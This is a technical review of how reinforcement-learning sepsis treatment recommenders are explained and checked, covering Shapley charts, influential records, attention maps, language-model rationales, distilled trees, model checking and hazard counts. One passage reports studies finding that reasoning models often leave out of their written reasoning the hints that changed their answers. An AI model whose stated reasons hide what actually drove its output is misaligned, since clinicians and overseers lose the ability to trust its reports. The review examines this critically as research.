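Suppose the only inputs are blood pressure and lactate, and the output is the probability that the program keeps the noradrenaline dose unchanged. The probability is 30% with neither measurement, 60% with blood pressure alone, 50% with lactate alone, and 100% with both. Adding blood pressure first raises the probability by 30 points, and adding it second raises it by 50, so its credit is the average, 40 points. Lactate gets the other 30 points of the total increase. The doctor would see two bars, with the longer one for blood pressure.

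Forty-eight measurements have about 280 trillion subsets, so programs have to estimate the sum. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes drawing subsets at random in proportion to their weights in the formula.

The bars explain the action, but a doctor could easily read them as explaining the outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, but the left turn leads to the destination by an equally long route. The sign therefore explains the turn but not the length of the journey. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, so the sign there explains both the turn and the outcome.

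The woman's noradrenaline dose resembles the first junction. To explain an outcome, Beechey and colleagues calculate the program's expected reward if it had to choose this one treatment with some measurements hidden but had full information for every other decision. The program is choosing between only two treatments, worth 62 and 60, so each measurement's credit for the outcome is its credit for the action multiplied by the two-point gap. Blood pressure gets 0.8 of a point, or 0.4 percentage points of survival. This credit is small, even though blood pressure largely determined the dose, because the program estimates that the dose hardly affects the outcome.

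Developers sometimes apply Shapley values to the Q-value. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), this explains the value function's predictions, not how well the program performs. The woman's age might be the longest bar in a chart of these Shapley values because older patients die more often, even if age lowers the value of every dose equally and so has no effect on the choice.

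The result also depends on how the computer handles a hidden measurement. Beechey and colleagues compare two cars that drive identically when the whole sign is visible. If the direction is hidden, one car uses the distance on the sign to choose its turn, and the other turns at random. The distance gets half the credit in the first car and none in the second.

Developers can fill in a hidden lactate value from patients whose other readings match. This may give credit to a measurement that the policy never uses, because that measurement is correlated with one the policy does use. Developers can instead take the lactate value from a random patient. An unused measurement then always gets zero credit, but the computer may have to evaluate impossible patients, such as one whose mean blood pressure is higher than her systolic pressure. Two correct charts of the same recommendation can therefore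 disagree, so each chart needs a label stating which method produced it.

*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) gives a clinical example. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative, and delirium is an acute state of confusion common in intensive care. Four measurements ranked highest for both the program's and the doctors' doses: inspired oxygen, heart rate, body temperature and platelet count. The next highest were the use of another sedative and the patient's level of consciousness for the doctors' policy, and bilirubin, a marker of liver function, for the program's.

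Few doctors would change a sedative because of the platelet count, so the count may be a proxy for how ill the patient is. The comparison helps raise such questions, but it cannot show that the program's doses prevent delirium. One off-policy evaluation method favored the program and another favored the doctors, with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

### Which past patients did the value come from?

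Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, trace an estimated value back to particular records by deleting them. A *transition* is one step of one patient's course, with her state, treatment, reward and next state. The influence of transition *j* on the Q-value of treatment *a* in state *s* is the change when the computer removes it:

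$$I_j(s,a)=\hat Q_{-j}(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the value of 62 is the average from nine similar patients whose doctors kept the noradrenaline dose. Eight of their records give a value of 58 and one gives 94. Without the ninth record, the average falls to 58, and the recommendation changes to lowering the dose, which has a value of 60. A doctor could check the ninth patient's chart to judge whether the recovery was typical. In a real calculation, deleting a record also changes the values of earlier states that lead to it. Gottesman and colleagues derive formulas that give the exact result for several estimators without repeating the whole calculation for each record.

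The method was tested on 346 treatment courses of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, containing 6,863 transitions. This test measured how much each transition influenced the estimated value of a whole policy, which recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar patients. Six transitions each changed the estimate by more than 5%, and an intensive-care doctor reviewed them.

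In one transition, which had an influence of 29%, the patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged and nobody had treated it. But he was alert, he was passing a normal amount of urine, and his pressure was normal just before and after, so the reviewer thought the reading was either an error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. After the researchers replaced it with the previous normal value, 80 mmHg, the transition was no longer influential. In another case, a patient deteriorated suddenly but seemed to receive fluid only at the next time step. The reviewer suspected a wrong time stamp, and moving two fluid doses one step earlier removed the flag.

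These are impressive finds for a review of six of nearly 7,000 records. The corrections were still educated guesses, because nobody could go back and check the patient's actual blood pressure. A reviewer who expects doctors to treat low blood pressure promptly might also mistake a real delay for an error and change it.

Some flags can be assessed without medical judgment. If an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, the estimate depends on a treatment course that the data don't cover beyond that point. The method is much weaker at detecting errors that affect many records. If hundreds of patients had their vasopressors stopped because their families chose comfort care, deleting any one patient's record would change the estimate very little. Low influence for every record therefore means only that the estimate doesn't depend heavily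 on any one of them.

### Which hours of the stay counted?

Importance charts usually describe a single state. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, notes that standard feature-importance methods capture little of how decisions depend on one another over time. A program that reads the patient's whole course could instead show which earlier hours affected the current dose.

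Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, built such a program for sepsis. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and learns to predict the dose that doctors gave instead of ranking doses by Q-value. The prediction is based on the patient's earlier states and doses, whether the patient survived, and how ill the patient was at the next step. To get a recommendation, the doctor sets the outcome to survival and enters target severity scores for the patient's organs. The network then predicts the dose that doctors gave in treatment courses with that outcome and those scores.

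A transformer assigns *attention weights* to the earlier items in its input, and these control how much information each item passes on. Plotting the weights seems an obvious way to explain the output, but Abdul Rahman and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Serrano and Smith that they are a noisy guide to what matters. They therefore adapted a method that combines the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. The computer starts with a table *R* in which each item is relevant only to itself, and updates it at every layer:

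$$\bar A=\text{mean over heads of }(\nabla A\odot A)^{+},\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

*A* is the layer's table of attention weights, and ∇*A* holds their gradients. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. The average is over the *heads*, which are parallel sets of attention weights.

The result is a heat map. In the published example, which explains one patient's fifth recommendation, the second and third time steps are the most relevant. The map also shows the relevance of the target scores that the user entered, and the one for the liver stands out. A doctor might reasonably misread this as a sign that the program had detected a liver problem.

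The map also doesn't show whether a bright item raised or lowered the recommended dose. If the second time step is bright, its low blood pressure may have raised the dose, or its good urine output may have lowered it. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes some evidence that counted against the recommendation. Abdul Rahman and colleagues say the map could alert clinicians to a program that relies on irrelevant measurements, but they did not test whether hiding the bright items changes the dose.

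### Reasons in words

A written rationale is the easiest explanation to read, but it can be the furthest from the calculation that produced the recommendation. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both fluid and a vasopressor. After the system has chosen, a language model receives the patient's state, the chosen treatment and relevant passages from a sepsis knowledge base, and is asked to explain the choice.

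One of the two published samples attributes the choice of a vasopressor to persistent low blood pressure and high lactate. This reasoning is medically sound, but the language model had no part in the decision and could have written the same sentence for any program that chose a vasopressor. Two other prediction models can also override the reinforcement-learning agent, so a plot of the agent's attention may explain a treatment that the system did not recommend.

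Kumar and colleagues report running the language model at a temperature of 4.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words. If one word is ten times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, the model picks it only about 1.6 times as often at 4.7. Asking twice about the same recommendation could easily produce different reasons. Kumar and colleagues call the rationales clinically sound but support this only with the two samples.

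R-LLMC, the system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, separates the choice from the explanation more carefully. A language model trained on doctors' decisions gives an exact probability for each of the 25 dose combinations, and R-LLMC draws eight candidates from these probabilities. A separate numerical model, the *critic*, estimates each candidate's long-term value twice. Where possible, R-LLMC discards candidates whose two estimates differ too much, then recommends the remaining candidate with the highest estimated value. A second language model then writes the rationale.

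The critic has a large effect. Suppose the language model gives a dose a probability of only 20%, but the critic ranks it above all the others. The system recommends it unless it is missing from all eight draws:

$$1-(1-0.2)^8=0.83$$

A dose that the language model would choose one time in five becomes the recommendation five times in six. The rationale writer does not receive the critic's estimates, so it cannot explain why this dose was chosen over the other candidates. The paper states this clearly and describes the rationale as an account of the visible evidence, not of the calculation. A screen listing the sampled doses, with both of the critic's estimates for each, would explain the recommendation more faithfully, and the system already has those numbers.

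The rationale writer was trained on explanations from another language model that had access to each patient's full course and outcome. The researchers removed the outcomes and rebuilt the explanations from earlier readings, but acknowledge that some hindsight may remain. The emphasis in the text could still reflect how patients later fared.

The researchers also checked 1,000 rationales against the patients' readings. Mentions of shock became more frequent as lactate rose, and mentions of kidney trouble as creatinine rose. This is a useful test of whether the text fits the chart, but not of whether lactate affected the dose, because they held each dose fixed and examined only the text.

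The text can still help a reader notice when a recommendation conflicts with the patient's condition. In the paper's illustration, the system recommends the highest fluid level for a patient who has stable blood pressure, normal lactate and a lot of fluid already. A reviewer sees these facts beside the recommendation and lowers the dose. The researchers invented the review to show the interface, and no clinicians tested it.

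R-LLMC's estimated value was 0.881 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. Ignoring the discount, that difference would mean a fall in mortality from about 17% to 6%. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient had two-thirds of the weight. At a hospital in Beijing, the advantage was much smaller and its interval included zero. Replacing the language model with a small numerical network gave a slightly higher model-based estimate (0.711 against 0.685), so the gain did not come from the readable component.

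Some systems write out their reasoning before they choose a treatment. SepsisAgent does this before each prescription, so the text can affect the dose, but it may still leave out the factor that determined the dose. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

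Tests without planted hints find far fewer problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models argued for the same answer to both. The researchers found this kind of unfaithful reasoning in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Contradictions are only one sign of unfaithful reasoning, and a model can consistently omit what influenced its answers. All these models are old. Neither 2026 sepsis paper measured how often its rationales reflect the real basis of a dose.

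### Testing faithfulness

A faithful explanation correctly describes what inside the program caused the recommendation, so we test faithfulness by changing something and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Asking doctors whether an explanation sounds right tests only its plausibility.

| Explanation | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap | Recalculate the values from the logged inputs and version | The screen shows different numbers from those that ranked the treatments |
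| Feature importance | Change the top-ranked measurements, then an equal number of low-ranked ones | Both changes alter the advice equally often |
| Influential record | Delete the record and fit the model again | The Q-value hardly moves |
| Attention map | Hide the bright time steps, then the dim ones | Hiding the dim ones has as much effect |
| Written reasons | Change the fact that the text cites, or add a fact known to change the dose | The advice stays the same, or the text omits the added fact |

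When a rationale is written after the program has chosen a treatment, developers can also ask the system that writes it to justify a treatment the program rejected. If it defends the rejected treatment just as confidently, the doctor can't use its confidence to judge the recommendation.

These tests can be misleading. Raising lactate while leaving everything else normal may create a patient unlike any in the records, and the program's response to her may be meaningless. In a model like the AI Clinician, a change in lactate affects the recommendation only if it moves the patient into another of the 750 states. If two measurements carry the same information, hiding either one can leave the recommendation unchanged even though the program uses both.

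An explanation can pass the test even when the advice is wrong. In the invented noon entry, for example, a chart could have shown faithfully that the outdated lactate value drove the large fluid dose.

### Can an explanation justify a decision?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a single recommendation cannot be explained with current methods. Their main examples are heat maps on medical images. A map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the program found there or whether its conclusion was correct. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the program found what she would have looked for. Most explanations are also approximations with errors of their own, so the doctor has two uncertain outputs to judge instead of one. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that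 explanations can help developers find faults and audit a system, but they would rely on thorough validation for confidence in individual decisions.

The argument applies fully to written rationales. Someone who already believes that low blood pressure calls for noradrenaline learns nothing about the program from a rationale that repeats this. Attention maps leave the same gap as maps of lungs. The doctor needs to know whether a dose will help, and even a perfectly faithful Shapley chart shows only why the program chose it.

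The best reply is that an explanation can give a doctor good reason to reject a recommendation, even if it can never justify accepting one. If a dose depends on an outdated lactate reading, or on a single record with a false blood-pressure reading, she has a specific, checkable reason to distrust it. Validation cannot give her that reason, because it describes average performance and she is treating one patient. For sepsis recommenders, retrospective validation is also too weak to justify the reliance Ghassemi and colleagues place on it, because the effective sample can be as small as 1.9 patients.

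I think the reply succeeds, but only for explanations that contain checkable facts. Those are mostly the simplest ones: the inputs with their times, the values of the alternatives, the number of similar patients and the most influential records. Defenders of Ghassemi and colleagues could fairly object that these facts describe the data and hardly explain the model. They should still get space on the screen before a heat map or a paragraph of reasons does. A doctor who checks them and finds nothing wrong has ruled out only a few faults, and the dose may still be wrong because of something the program never measured, such as the woman's weak heart.

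## Can a whole treatment policy be read and checked?

A treatment policy can have a serious fault that no single recommendation reveals. Suppose a program largely repeats the fluid dose that the patient received four hours earlier. Each recommendation looks reasonable, because doctors usually choose reasonable doses and often continue them. The fault appears only when someone compares patients who had the same last dose but whose conditions differ greatly.

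Other faults affect so few patients that a reviewer may never come across an example. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, searched sepsis records for patients with very low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in their vessels. These patients accounted for 661 of 984,269 data points, so someone reading 1,000 points at random would have about an even chance of seeing none of them. Developers have therefore looked for ways to examine a policy as a whole.

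### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a treatment. It might ask whether the mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, then whether lactate is above 4 mmol/L. Each possible endpoint is called a leaf. In *policy distillation*, a developer runs a neural network on many patient states, records its recommendations, and fits a tree that reproduces them. *Fidelity* is the share of *N* test states on which the tree *T* and the network's policy π recommend the same treatment:

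$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[T(x_i)=\pi(x_i)\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't.

Lan, Yu and Charles (2025), in *From Black Box to Bedside*, trained neural networks on MIMIC-III and distilled them into shallow trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998, meaning the trees differed from the networks on at most two recommendations in 1,000. If these mismatches were independent, at least 97% of fourteen-step treatment courses would contain none.

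A shallow tree can copy a network this closely only if the network's policy is fairly simple on the tested states. The average can also hide errors in rare treatments. In one group of patients with low blood pressure, doctors gave neither fluid nor a vasopressor in 83% of hourly steps. A tree that always chose "no treatment" would match those doctors 83% of the time but would never recommend treatment for the patients who needed it. Developers should therefore report fidelity separately for each treatment.

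Lan and colleagues also trained the network to stay closer to doctors' choices, which raised its agreement with them from 0.231 to 0.906 without lowering its estimated value. The resulting policy mostly matches current practice, so a reviewer would do best to concentrate on the 9% of decisions where it differs.

Trees can also grow too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a study from outside medicine, distilled controllers with 50 inputs into decision trees. Each tree had at most 15 questions on any path, but about 1,800 questions overall and as many leaves. A tree that size would be longer than the AI Clinician's whole policy, which is a table of 750 states. A doctor could still follow one patient's path through the tree, but that would explain only one recommendation.

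Small copying errors can also lead to larger ones. If the tree gives less fluid than the network would, the patient may enter states that the network's own patients seldom reach, so the tree had few examples of them in its training data. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this problem by repeatedly adding the states the tree reaches to that data. For sepsis, developers would have to get those states from simulated patients, so the tree would depend on the quality of the simulator.

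Developers can avoid the copying problem by making the tree itself the policy, so that it doesn't have to approximate a hidden network. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits trees to doctors' choices for 11,482 sepsis patients, and for people with rheumatoid arthritis, then derives candidate policies from those trees. But a policy built this way can improve on doctors' decisions only by choosing among treatments they already use.

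### Recommending only where doctors disagree

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) shortened the policy by limiting when it makes a recommendation. They used 15,653 MIMIC-III intensive-care stays with low blood pressure, divided into one-hour steps. The options were no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both. The policy chooses among these only where doctors treated similar patients differently, and otherwise follows usual practice.

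To find those situations, the researchers scored the similarity of two patients' measurements, *x* and *x′*:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\lVert w\odot x-w\odot x'\rVert^{2}\right)$$

The weights *w* give more influence to measurements that help predict which treatment doctors give. Identical patients score 1, and patients who score at least 0.95 count as neighbors. A treatment is an available option if at least 20 neighbors received it. A moment with two or more options is a *decision point*. The researchers grouped similar decision points into *decision regions* and split any group in which patients on different treatments differed too much. This reduced 102,844 hours of low blood pressure to 19 regions.

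The whole policy then fits in one chart. The records also provide much better evidence about it, since it recommends only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Its effective sample size was between 705 and 785, depending on the reward, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Many sepsis policies have effective sample sizes of a few dozen patients or fewer.

Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of the program with different rewards and inspected them region by region. In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low, and lactate and urine output looked normal. Doctors tended to give vasopressors, but two versions recommended no treatment, which seems sensible. In region 6, patients had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor and needed high levels of oxygen. The program tended to recommend more of both, although the extra fluid could enter their lungs.

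The recommendations for regions 17 and 18 were the most alarming. These patients had the lowest blood pressure, yet two of the three versions recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of these patients did badly whatever doctors gave them, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating. Unrecorded decisions to stop life support could have the same effect. A clinician can see at once from a chart with 19 regions that the algorithm recommends no treatment for the sickest patients, but she might read many individual cases before noticing it.

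Readers cannot see from the chart any errors that arose when the researchers built the regions. The researchers counted a patient's continuous time in a region as one visit and combined all the drugs given during it. Longer visits leave more time for treatment, so the "no treatment" group will contain disproportionately many short visits, including those of patients who recovered quickly on their own. This could make withholding treatment look better than it is.

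The researchers also read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy, and found general plans but no reasons for specific treatments. Their policy gives no doses and covers only patients with a mean pressure below 65. It also cannot advise against a habit that nearly all doctors share, because it makes recommendations only where they disagree.

### Adding written rules

Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi*, combine a neural network's Q-values with written rules. Some rules come from clinical guidelines. The program extracts others from a previously trained neural network, so those can repeat that network's mistakes in readable form.

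One example is "if mean arterial pressure is low and lactate is high, recommend a medium vasopressor dose". Delphi gives each condition a score between 0 and 1 using the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then multiplies the scores by a learned confidence in the rule. For a patient with a pressure of 55, a lactate of 3.8 and a rule confidence of 0.8, the rule's support is

$$0.8\times\sigma\!\left(\frac{65-55}{5}\right)\times\sigma\!\left(\frac{3.8-2.5}{2}\right)=0.8\times0.88\times0.66=0.46$$

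The paper rounds the scores up and gets 0.50. At noon, the woman with pneumonia has a pressure of 67. The support would be 0.22 with her old lactate of 4.1 and would fall to 0.15 with the newer lactate of 2.2.

A reviewer can trace these numbers by hand, which is an advantage over a neural network. But Delphi weighs the rules against the Q-values rather than treating them as prohibitions, so a high enough Q-value can presumably outweigh a guideline. The main results include no count of how often the final advice broke a rule.

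Delphi's value estimates leave it unclear whether its rules help. By ordinary weighted importance sampling, Delphi scored 1.47 and the best version of the AI Clinician scored 0.94. When Tao and colleagues averaged the estimate over 100 random resamples of the data, Delphi scored slightly better without its rules (0.80) than with them (0.78), and the best version of the AI Clinician scored 0.87.

In the study, eight intensive-care physicians rated Delphi's recommendations for 50 sepsis patients and the treatments doctors had actually given them, without being told which were which. They used seven-point scales for safety, effectiveness, understandability, trust and satisfaction, and judged whether they would adopt each treatment.

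| Measure | Historical treatment | Delphi | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.54 | 5.01 | 10.4% |
| Understandability | 4.96 | 5.40 | 8.9% |
| Trust | 4.78 | 5.20 | 8.8% |
| Would adopt | 78.00% | 83.75% | 5.75 percentage points |
| Time spent reviewing | 4.18 s | 12.1 s | Not applicable |

The safety gain is about half a point on a seven-point scale, not a 10.4% reduction in harm. The adoption rates are consistent with 335 and 312 acceptances out of 400 verdicts, which would be one per physician for each patient. Even if the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in adoption would run from about 0.3 to 11 percentage points. But each physician rated many cases, so the verdicts were not independent.

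The blinding was probably weak too, because Delphi's advice comes with a written explanation. The physicians spent nearly three times as long on Delphi's advice. Tao and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of reflection, but the physicians may just have had more to read. In a separate 30-item comparison, the physicians gave Delphi with explanations a safety score of 4.0 and an ordinary recommender without explanations 3.8. The two systems also gave different advice, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

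Above all, no patient received the treatments Delphi recommended, and a treatment that raters judge safer can still lead to more deaths. The raters saw only the patient's record, while the original doctors had seen the patient and may have had good reasons they never wrote down. The physicians' most common reason for rejecting Delphi's advice, at 30%, was that it had left out key factors, which also points to missing information.

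### Calculating what a policy will do

*Model checking* calculates exactly how likely an event is in a mathematical model. Gross (*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, 2026) applied it to ICU-Sepsis, the public simulator in which a random policy does about as well as the clinicians' policy. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (*ICU-Sepsis*, 2024) built the simulator from the records of about 17,000 patients to compare learning algorithms, and they warn against using it to guide medical practice.

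Once a policy has fixed the treatment in every state, the simulator needs only one list of next-state probabilities per state. The result is the policy's *induced Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the current one:

$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

Gross gives an example with four states, which we can call *admitted*, *still ill*, *survived* and *died*. The policy's only choice is between two treatments at admission.

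| Current state | Treatment | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | A | Still ill 70%, survived 30% |
| Admitted | B | Still ill 40%, died 60% |
| Still ill | A | Survived 80%, died 20% |

The query "What is the probability that the patient eventually survives?" is written P₌?(◇ survived), where ◇ means "eventually". Under a policy that always gives A, the patient can survive at once or after a further period of illness:

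$$P(\Diamond\,\text{survived})=0.3+0.7\times0.8=0.86$$

If the policy gives B at admission, the probability of survival is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Every policy in this model has a survival probability between 32% and 86%. A more specific query is the probability of surviving without ever being in the *still ill* state, which is 30% under A.

COOL-MC answers such queries for all of ICU-Sepsis's 717 states, including one added for admission. The best possible policy has a survival rate of 87.5%, and the worst has a rate of 63.3%. Under every policy, at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state with low blood pressure, defined as the lowest quarter of readings. At most 46.7% of patients can survive without entering a state in the top quarter for organ failure.

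These limits, which Gross calls "hard bounds", apply only to the simulator and depend on its averaging rule for rare treatments. That rule hides any rare treatment that is worse than all the common ones. Under the alternative death rule, even a random policy does far worse than the "worst case" of 63.3%.

The probabilities are also estimates, which can be based on as few as 21 records. Suppose the 80% in the small example came from 20 survivors among 25 patients. The 95% interval would be 59% to 93%, so survival under A could be from 72% to 95%. The calculated 86% would still be correct for the model, but proving a result for the model does not prove it for real patients.

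### A policy that followed earlier doses

Gross also trained a neural network on the simulator, starting with examples from the best possible policy. During further training, a safety mechanism called a *shield* replaced any suboptimal choice. The finished network reached the maximum survival rate of 87.5%, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed a problem.

In the induced chain, the network recommended no treatment in 32.4% of states. About 54% of simulated patients reached a state where it recommended the highest fluid dose without a vasopressor, and 10% reached one where it recommended the highest dose of both. Gross then removed each of the 47 inputs in turn, rebuilt the chain and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival the most. In a separate test that shuffled one input at a time, the previous fluid dose ranked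 as the most important input in 93.4% of states.

Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which would be a serious fault. A less worrying explanation is that the previous dose may be a convenient way to tell the simulator's states apart. The network only has to do that to copy the best policy, because the simulator gives the network the same 47 average readings every time a patient enters a given state.

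Either way, the dependence could be dangerous outside the simulator. If a blocked drip had interrupted a patient's fluid, the low previous dose would not indicate how much she needed. Gross's result gives developers a specific reason to test such cases.

### Counting dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues started with the dangers instead of the policy. Their team included safety engineers from the University of York and the AI Clinician's developers. With clinical experts, they defined four situations in which a dose would probably be too high or too low, then counted how often doctors had given such doses. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

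| Hazardous dose | Patients at risk | Data points at risk | Doctors gave the hazardous dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 356 (54%) |
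| More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, over 10 litres of fluid retained, central venous pressure at least 15 | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Overall, doctors made one of these choices at 21,489 data points (2.2%). The table's last column adds up to 1,000 more, presumably because some points fit two definitions. At the same points, the AI Clinician recommended a hazardous dose 20,079 times, about 6% less often than doctors. It did better in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant.

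The researchers then retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice. The number of hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, which is 12% below the doctors' figure but less than 6% below the original AI Clinician's. The researchers counted these recommendations in the same data they had used for training.

The size of the penalty may partly explain this. Survival is worth 200 points more than death, so the 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival. The program will still choose a hazardous dose if it estimates a larger survival benefit, and a few patients who survived by chance can produce such an estimate. Grouping patients may also contribute, since patients with pressures of 54 and 60 can share a state and therefore get the same advice. A rule that used the patient's actual readings to block the four hazardous doses would remove them all.

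Festor and colleagues say that retraining improved safety without substantially reducing the policy's value. They estimated that value at 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. These values are not believable as survival estimates. If we ignore the discount, 99.5 would mean one death in 400 patients, and 0 would mean that half the doctors' patients died. Actual mortality in the AI Clinician's original data was 22.5%.

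The comparison with doctors needs similar caution. Patients whose doctors left very low blood pressure untreated tended to be less ill by other measures, so some doctors may have tolerated it on purpose. Patients with certain brain hemorrhages may need unusually high pressure. The data also still included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Festor and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They did not assess whether patients given the "hazardous" doses had worse outcomes.

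### What each check can establish

| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree | How often the tree matches the network on tested states | Whether the network's advice is good |
| Decision regions | What the policy recommends in each region, using only treatments with reasonable support | Doses, and habits that nearly all doctors share |
| Delphi's rules | Which rules supported a recommendation, and how strongly | Whether the final advice always obeys them |
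| Model checking | Exact probabilities in the simulator | Whether real patients respond in the same way |
| Hazard scenarios | How often the policy recommends a listed hazardous dose for recorded patients | Other hazards, and where the policy would lead patients over time |

Developers can combine some of these methods. Gross suggests calculating the probability that a policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, which is close to Festor and colleagues' first hazard. The hazard count checks the policy's recommendations for patients whom doctors treated. Model checking could estimate how often the policy itself would put patients in danger, if the simulator were good enough.

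The automated checks might all miss the half-litre of fluid recommended for the woman with a weak heart. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients with heart failure as a hazard that a full system should cover, but a program cannot test for it if the records do not include heart function. A clinician reading a short decision tree might notice that it has no branch for heart function, which is a good reason to keep policies readable even when software can check them.

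Developers also have to repeat these checks whenever they retrain the program, and hospitals cannot rely on a check of an earlier version. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that changing the inputs, time step, reward or even the random seed could significantly alter a sepsis policy.

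## Do explanations change what doctors prescribe?

Decision trees, model checking and hazard counts are tools for developers. A doctor gets a recommended dose and perhaps an explanation, and researchers can test whether the explanation changes what she prescribes. In sepsis, it is much harder to test whether the change improves the prescription, because experts don't agree on the correct dose.

Suppose researchers show the 16:00 chart of the woman with pneumonia to two groups of doctors. The group without advice prescribes an average of 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline. The other group sees the program's recommendation to stay at 0.14 and prescribes an average of 0.13. The advice had an *influence* of 0.03, but the experiment doesn't show whether 0.13 is better for her than 0.10, which it would have to be for the advice to count as an *improvement*.

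Most experiments measure influence, which can overstate or understate how useful an explanation is. An explanation that makes doctors follow every recommendation more closely has a lot of influence, but it does harm whenever the recommendation is wrong. An explanation can be very useful without changing the average influence. If half the advice is good, and the explanation moves doctors 40 mL closer to the program's fluid dose when the advice is good and 40 mL further away when it is bad, the average shift is the same as with no explanation.

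### Advice from the AI Clinician

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor completed 16 trials on a computer, the first four for practice, with cases from a set of 24 MIMIC-III patients. In each trial the doctor read the patient's measurements and chose a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. Experts had chosen half of the cases to include some where the AI Clinician agreed with the patient's original doctors on both drugs, some where it agreed on one, and some where it agreed on neither. The other half were less ill patients, each typical of one of 12 clusters in the data.

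Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, they saw only the patient's data, and in another they also saw a chart of the doses that doctors in MIMIC-III had given to patients in the same state. The other two showed the AI Clinician's doses, with or without a list of five measurements as an explanation. The table gives the average shift from the doses doctors chose without advice. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the extra information had no effect.

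| Extra information | Fluid shift (mL/h) | p | Vasopressor shift (µg/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI doses and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

A shift of 90 mL/h would add up to 360 mL over one of the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, so the advice mattered. The explanation made almost no further difference, but this estimate is imprecise. The standard deviations of the two fluid shifts were 83 and 60 mL/h. If these describe the variation between the 24 cases, the 95% interval for the explanation's own effect runs from roughly 45 mL/h less fluid to 35 mL/h more. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

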